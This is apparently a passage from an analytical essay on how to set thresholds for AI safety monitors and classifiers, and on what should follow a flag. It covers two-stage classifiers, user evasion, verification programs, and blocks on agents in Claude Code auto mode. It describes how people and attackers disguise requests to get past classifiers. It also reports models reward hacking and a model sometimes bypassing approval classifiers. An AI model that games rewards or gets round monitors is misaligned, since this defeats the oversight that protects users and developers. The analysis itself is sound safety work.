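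The 85% figure also has two meanings. In August it covered all biology fallbacks, including those from correct flags. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, it covered benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. A virologist might have noticed little improvement, since questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

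The cybersecurity figures more clearly reflect both accuracy and policy. Programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic calls this a reduction in false positives, but attributes part of it to a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests that the old policy was meant to block weren't false positives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

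### Two-stage monitors

A developer can also have a second, more accurate monitor check the first one's flags. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a probe that takes little compute reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the two scores are combined with weights of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier.

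The second classifier reads the answer together with the question. The previous generation judged them separately, so attackers could get the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless by itself.

In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the probe's flags. The second stage probably helps scientists in particular, because the probe alone flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

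Users never learn about the flags that the second stage clears, so they can't react to them. At the first stage, e is therefore zero and C_f covers only some extra computing. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1, that computing as 0.01 and a miss as 10,000, the first threshold can be as low as about one in a million. The correction for evasion and exit applies only to the second threshold.

The second stage cannot catch misconduct that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of misconduct and the second catches 97% of the misconduct that reaches it, the system catches about 95%.

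The researchers compared four systems, paying outside testers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
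| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The original classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, while the final system adds about 1%. The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for these savings, because testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system and would have found only about 1.7 at the other two-stage system's rate.

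The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues had allowed refusals of public chatbot conversations to rise by up to 0.5%, while the later researchers set the previous-generation system to refuse 0.1% of those conversations.

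In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers instead gave the probe two thresholds and had a language model, which takes more computing to run, judge the cases that scored between them. Setting the thresholds further apart uses more computing but leaves fewer decisions to the probe alone.

### Thresholds on real traffic

The threshold rule requires a probability, but most monitors produce a score. To check that a certain score means a 0.06% chance of misconduct, an operator would have to label thousands of requests with that score, because even 10,000 of them would contain only about six cases of misconduct. Operators therefore usually choose a false positive rate they can tolerate and find the threshold that produces it. That choice still implies a view of how bad it is to miss misconduct.

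A detector may flag more benign prompts from real users than its threshold was set to allow. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) used a curated set of benign prompts to choose thresholds that should have flagged 5% of them. On prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded the 5% target. Setting the thresholds with a similar number of real prompts gave lower rates, so the problem was the kind of prompt used.

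*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure with AI agents. When the legitimate tasks changed, a threshold that had raised no false alarms on 192 calibration examples flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. For the first model, the stricter calibration also cut true detections from 11 of 19 to one.

A small increase in the false positive rate can send many more benign items to review. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter sends reviewers 500 legitimate messages a day at a false positive rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%. The paper tests conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of known benign examples. This method can guarantee a false positive rate on average, but only if future benign items resemble those examples. That condition fails when users change their wording after being flagged.

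A smaller problem is that coarse scores can prevent an operator from setting the threshold at exactly the intended false positive rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 rated text for harm in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Many items tied, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate flagged only 23 of 3,846 benign records, or 0.6%. Lowering the threshold to the next score could have caught more misuse, but it would have pushed the false positive rate above 1%.

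An operator can avoid much of this by testing a monitor on live requests without acting on its flags, which engineers call a shadow deployment. The 0.05% figure for Anthropic's two-stage system comes from such a test in December 2025. A shadow deployment can't measure how users react, though, because they don't know the new monitor has flagged them.

### Different thresholds for different users

The same request can be more suspicious from one sender than from another. For example, one in 1,000 requests to test a certain kind of software for weaknesses might be malicious when they come from an unknown account, but only one in 50,000 when they come from a vetted security company. With the threshold of 0.0006, the operator should flag the request from the unknown account and allow the one from the vetted company. If the monitor's score reflects only the text, the operator needs to set a higher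 score threshold for the vetted company.

Professionals also tend to lose more from a false flag and may have the skills to move to another model, so C_f and e are probably higher for them. Both would raise the threshold further.

Anthropic applies this idea by offering a strict version of a model, Fable, and a looser version of the same model, Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded the verification programs through which cybersecurity and life sciences organizations can apply for Mythos. The life sciences program loosens only the safeguards that affect professional research, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen account.

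A looser threshold attracts people who want to misuse it. In the example, the vetted group would no longer deserve its exemption if the malicious share of its requests rose thirtyfold, to about one in 1,700. That could happen quickly if the operator relied on users to describe their own jobs.

### Measuring the reaction

A company with access to its own logs could estimate e, and learn something about D.

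Rewording after a block is easy to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises users that editing a message before retrying often helps, so many people who reword are following the company's advice. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory, so users may edit words that didn't cause the block. People also reword unflagged requests when they dislike an answer. To measure evasion, the company would need to subtract that normal rate, then have reviewers compare the original and reworded requests without knowing which came first. A rewording would count as evasion if it described the task less accurately than the original.

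The company can easily miss departures if it counts only closed accounts. A chemist may keep using Claude for email but take all chemistry questions elsewhere. It would be better to track whether flagged users send fewer requests on the flagged subject, and to ask some of them whether they switched models or gave up.

Successful appeals show that some flags were wrong, but not how many. If users appeal 50 of 1,000 flags and win 40 times, reviewers have overturned 80% of the appealed flags but 4% of all flags. The 950 flags that nobody appealed could be mostly correct or mostly false. A later fall in appeals could mean that the monitor has improved or that users have given up on appealing, so the company should also review a random sample of the unappealed flags.

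The most reliable way to measure how false flags affect evasion is to vary the threshold at random. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100,000 users to a strict threshold and another 100,000 to a looser one, and each user sends 100 benign requests. The strict threshold wrongly flags 0.4% of the requests, or 40,000, and the looser one 0.2%, or 20,000. If reviewers estimate that the first group sent 5,000 disguised requests and the second 3,000, the extra 20,000 false flags led to 2,000 extra disguised requests. So e for evasion is about 0.1 disguised requests per false flag. The results also suggest that about 1,000 disguised requests in each group had nothing to do with false flags.

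The company should assign thresholds to whole accounts rather than single requests, because people learn from repeated flags. Assigning them to whole organizations would be better still, because colleagues share tips. The test would need to last long enough for habits to form. To avoid letting dangerous requests through, the company could vary the threshold only within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless.

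Estimating D is harder. For evasion, testers could apply honest users' disguises to known dangerous requests and measure how many more the monitor missed. The company would also need to know how often real attackers use the same disguises. For exit, the relevant misconduct happens on someone else's system, which the company's logs don't cover.

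## What should follow a flag?

An operator that has chosen a threshold still has to decide what happens to a flagged request. In the inequality (f − f′) × L > k, the threshold determines f, the chance of a flag, and what happens after a flag determines L, the loss it causes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 3.4% of a chemist's requests, and disguising a request takes one minute and always prevents a flag. Disguising every request then saves time on average if a flag delays the chemist by more than about 29 minutes.

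The losses below are invented, but the order is probably right for most users:

| What follows the flag | Loss per flag | Average loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| A visible switch to a slightly weaker model | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| A refusal that a quick appeal usually reverses | 11 minutes | 22 seconds |
| A refusal | 30 minutes | 61 seconds |
| A wait for a human reviewer | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
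| A closed account | 40 hours | 82 minutes |

With a visible switch or a quick appeal, the chemist has no reason to spend a minute disguising the request. The appeal row assumes that an appeal takes five minutes and produces the answer in time four times out of five. If the decision arrives after the work is due, the appeal adds five minutes to the loss. Human review causes no delay if the reviewer reads the exchange after the model has answered, but then a malicious user gets an answer too.

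Few operators would close an account over one flag, but even a small risk of closure matters when the usual consequence is mild. If one flag in 1,000 ends in a closed account, that adds 2.4 minutes to the average loss from a flag, which more than doubles the loss from a visible switch.

A silent downgrade avoids any immediate reaction, but it also rules out explanations and appeals, so nobody corrects the mistakes. Users who know that silent downgrades exist may also overestimate how common they are. Suppose an operator secretly downgrades 0.03% of requests, 5% of all answers disappoint users, and users blame the safeguard for a tenth of those. They would then think that 0.5% of requests are downgraded, about 17 times the real rate.

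A software fault can also turn a mild consequence into a severe one. According to yurukusa's *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an unofficial troubleshooting page, a false positive in some June 2026 versions of Claude Code blocked everything that followed in the session, even "hi". Rewording didn't help, so users had good reason to start a new session or open another tool rather than disguise their requests.

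### A block is not a violation

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". ConductAtlas, which analyzes companies' terms, dates this version to November 12, 2026. The policy forbids users from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails or opening several accounts to get around them. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account.

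In theory, this is close to the response that the inequality implies. An honest user who writes plainly and is blocked loses only the answer, so L stays small. A user who disguises a request risks a penalty, which makes k larger. If a disguise carries a 1% chance of losing an account worth 40 hours of work, it adds an expected loss of 24 minutes of work.

The words "by itself" leave it unclear, though, whether Anthropic would begin to suspect a security team that runs into 50 blocks in a week. The rule against bypassing guardrails is also vague about harmless requests. Its example is instructing the model to produce harmful output, which a toxicology student with a coded question isn't doing. Since Anthropic recommends editing blocked messages, it would have to distinguish edits that clarify a request from edits that mislead the classifier. Punishing both would discourage users from explaining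 their requests honestly.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on where Claude is available, so most of these bans may be unrelated to the content of a request. If 1% of the bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly closed 14,500 accounts.

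### Who gets a looser monitor

Professionals whose work looks dangerous can sometimes apply for verified access, proving who they are in exchange for fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. OpenAI divides its Daybreak program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, into Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
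| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialized security models |

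Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Both companies limit the standard approval to internal work, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate agreement.

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for research and development. When Anthropic announced the program with Fable 5.1, it had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but the program is only for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. A biologist outside those institutions has no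 honest way to get a looser monitor through this program, even with a good explanation.

The companies argue that verification lets them offer capabilities they would otherwise have to withhold. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards. To reduce misuse, the company asks applicants for identification and details of their work, though *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that this won't prevent all misuse. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access to them, and its October 2026 program page describes a more cautious approach to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

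### What the honest route costs

Users can avoid flags by getting verified instead of disguising their requests. The earlier user, with a 40% flag rate, loses 30 minutes per flag and can disguise any request in one minute. Suppose applying for verification takes an hour, and approval cuts the flag rate to 1%. The user then loses an average of 0.3 minutes per request, so after 86 requests verification has taken less total time than disguise would have. If approval only cuts the flag rate to 5%, the average loss is 1.5 minutes per request, and disguise takes less time however many requests the user sends.

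For frequent users, refusals after approval can matter more than the application paperwork. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Daybreak Red. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, the only tier that individuals can normally apply for.

Some of these refusals come from settings rather than classifiers. Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's Codex app, so approved users have to switch it on. At Anthropic, an administrator usually has to assign the access to a workspace or a role. If a Red Team organization exceeds its 75-person limit, every workspace loses access until the number comes down.

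For occasional users, the application itself is the obstacle. Claude Code's safeguards blocked a security fix while the engineer who writes as techtipsy was working on a product. In a post dated November 19, 2026, techtipsy rejected the verification program because of the wait, the demand for an ID or passport, the loss of any exemption from data retention, and the chance of being turned down anyway. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. An occasional user making 20 security requests a year would take more than four years to reach the 86 requests in the example.

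The block was apparently a mistake, so the engineer shouldn't have needed verification, yet the remedy offered was a process meant for security professionals. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a similar case. Its writer asked Claude Code to explain how a malicious software package stole login tokens, and got a block message with a link to the verification program. In this case the remedy fits the request, since Defense Access covers malware analysis.

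In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By early December, its target was two days for the Defense Access tier and two weeks for the Red Team Access tier, where high demand was causing delays. Two days is tolerable for planned work but too long for a company whose systems are under attack, as Hugging Face's were over a weekend in July, so such a company has to apply before it needs the access.

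Approval can also be quick. Anthropic lifted its default block on basic penetration testing and bug hunting for a user at the company Fintable, according to its e-mail *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher on OpenAI's forum wrote that Anthropic had verified them instantly, while OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed its identity check. OpenAI's support staff told the researcher they couldn't escalate the case, and its help page confirms that Support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. An appeal like that doesn't shrink L or give the applicant much of a hearing.

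Anthropic asks applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that it also checks government ID. These demands make it harder for a criminal to gain access with a false job description. They also put off honest people who don't trust the companies with their documents, and users in some countries can't apply to Daybreak.

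The complaint about data retention is only partly right. Anthropic retains data from the program to detect misuse, and by default requires that people be able to review automated flags. Without the text, a reviewer can't tell a false flag from a correct one. But organizations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control and, by default, do the human review themselves. That could make it much easier for an honest user to explain a flag, because a company's own staff know whether a penetration test was authorized, though it might also make things easier for a dishonest employee.

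Small teams have the most trouble getting into the higher tiers. Individuals can't get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognized credential, such as recent credit for finding a published flaw, must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anyone in Red Team Access must use organization-controlled devices and either replace access keys every seven days or stop using them. These rules protect against stolen accounts, but a large security department probably meets most of them already, while a two-person firm has to do extra work to comply. The smaller firm therefore has a stronger reason to choose an open-weight model, even if both firms are flagged at the same rate.

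### Flags on a model in training

A developer who finds a suspicious attempt during training can lower its reward or have someone investigate it. Lowering the reward changes the model even if the flag was wrong, and penalizing a model's reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. Investigating lets a person decide what went wrong before the model is changed.

Investigation can also work with a much less precise monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 attempts, of which 50 are real cheating and 950 are honest. Penalizing every flag would penalize 19 honest attempts for each cheat. A reviewer who reads 100 of the flags at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one cheat, and will probably find about five. If they all exploit the same loophole in a test, the developer can repair the test. Exploiting that loophole then no longer earns reward, and the model hasn't lost any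 reward for honest reasoning.

The main argument for penalties is that cheating keeps earning reward while someone investigates, and the model may get better at it. Some misconduct also has no loophole that a developer can close. If a task rewards flattering the user, for instance, someone has to judge each answer. In such cases, the developer can have reviewers clear false flags before any penalty applies, or drop flagged attempts from training.

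Anthropic and OpenAI treated their accidental grading of reasoning as an error, so they evidently meant to keep reasoning out of the reward, at least in those runs. Anthropic also reviews training data to learn how models behave. Its launch post for Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 attempted reward hacking, and succeeded at it, less often than Mythos 5. The post doesn't mention whether flagged attempts also lost reward.

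Investigating flags can still put some pressure on a model to avoid detection. If a developer trains eight versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may cheat less, or its cheating may just be harder to detect. But choosing one of eight versions gives at most three bits of information about the monitor, while a penalty can influence thousands of training updates. The pressure grows if the developer keeps changing and rerunning the training until the flags disappear.

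### What a blocked agent is told

Monitors can also block AI agents, and the developer then has to decide what to tell the agent about the block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, itself a Claude model, decides whether the agent may run a command. A fast first check allows or flags each command, and a slower second check reviews the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

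It also missed more of the actions that should have been caught. Among 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, the first check missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few examples, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, the full system missed 5.7%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and told to look for a safer way to do the task, not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person. If no one is available to ask, the process ends. Anthropic estimates that a false positive usually leads to only one retry.

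At a 0.4% false positive rate, three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, and an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to accumulate 20 false blocks. The errors won't be fully independent, because an agent that retries a similar command may trigger the same error. Still, when a person is called in, there will usually be something worth reviewing, unlike in a system that asks about every command.

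The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In the inequality, better wording doesn't lower f′, so the agent gains nothing from it. The agent also can't clear up a false positive by explaining itself truthfully. To resolve one honestly, it has to rely on the user, who can approve the action in plain words or, as Anthropic explains in its settings guide, list the code repositories and domains that the organization trusts.

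Error rates can be much higher when it is unclear what the user has authorized. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 scenarios that differed in, among other things, how much an action could affect. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions and missed 81% of the excessive ones. Some of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. Among the actions that should have reached it, the false positive rate was 31.9% and the miss rate was 70.3%. At that false positive rate, three acceptable actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 31 times, even if the errors were independent.

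Blocked agents sometimes look for another route. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals and auto mode's classifiers, although it ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessor. An honest retry and an attempt to get around a block can both begin with a different action toward the same goal. The limit on blocks helps in both cases because it restricts how long an agent can keep trying alternatives before a person checks.

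Calling in a person helps only if that person is paying attention. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and saw a clearly dangerous command in one of their permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline is direct evidence that repeated requests wear reviewers down.

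Many users respond to the prompts by switching them off. In the same post, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These figures are the closest thing to a count of honest users turning off a monitor, but the prompts aren't strictly false positives, because they appear by rule, before anyone has judged a command suspicious. Anthropic also published the figures while arguing for auto mode.

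Auto mode removes most of these interruptions, but users still have one strong reason to turn it off. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. Someone with a legitimate reason to take such an action has to turn auto mode off or run the command by hand. If they forget to turn it back on, one false block can remove the monitor from everything the agent does afterward. Anthropic could check for this by comparing how often users permanently leave auto mode after blocks they can override with how often they do so after blocks they can't.
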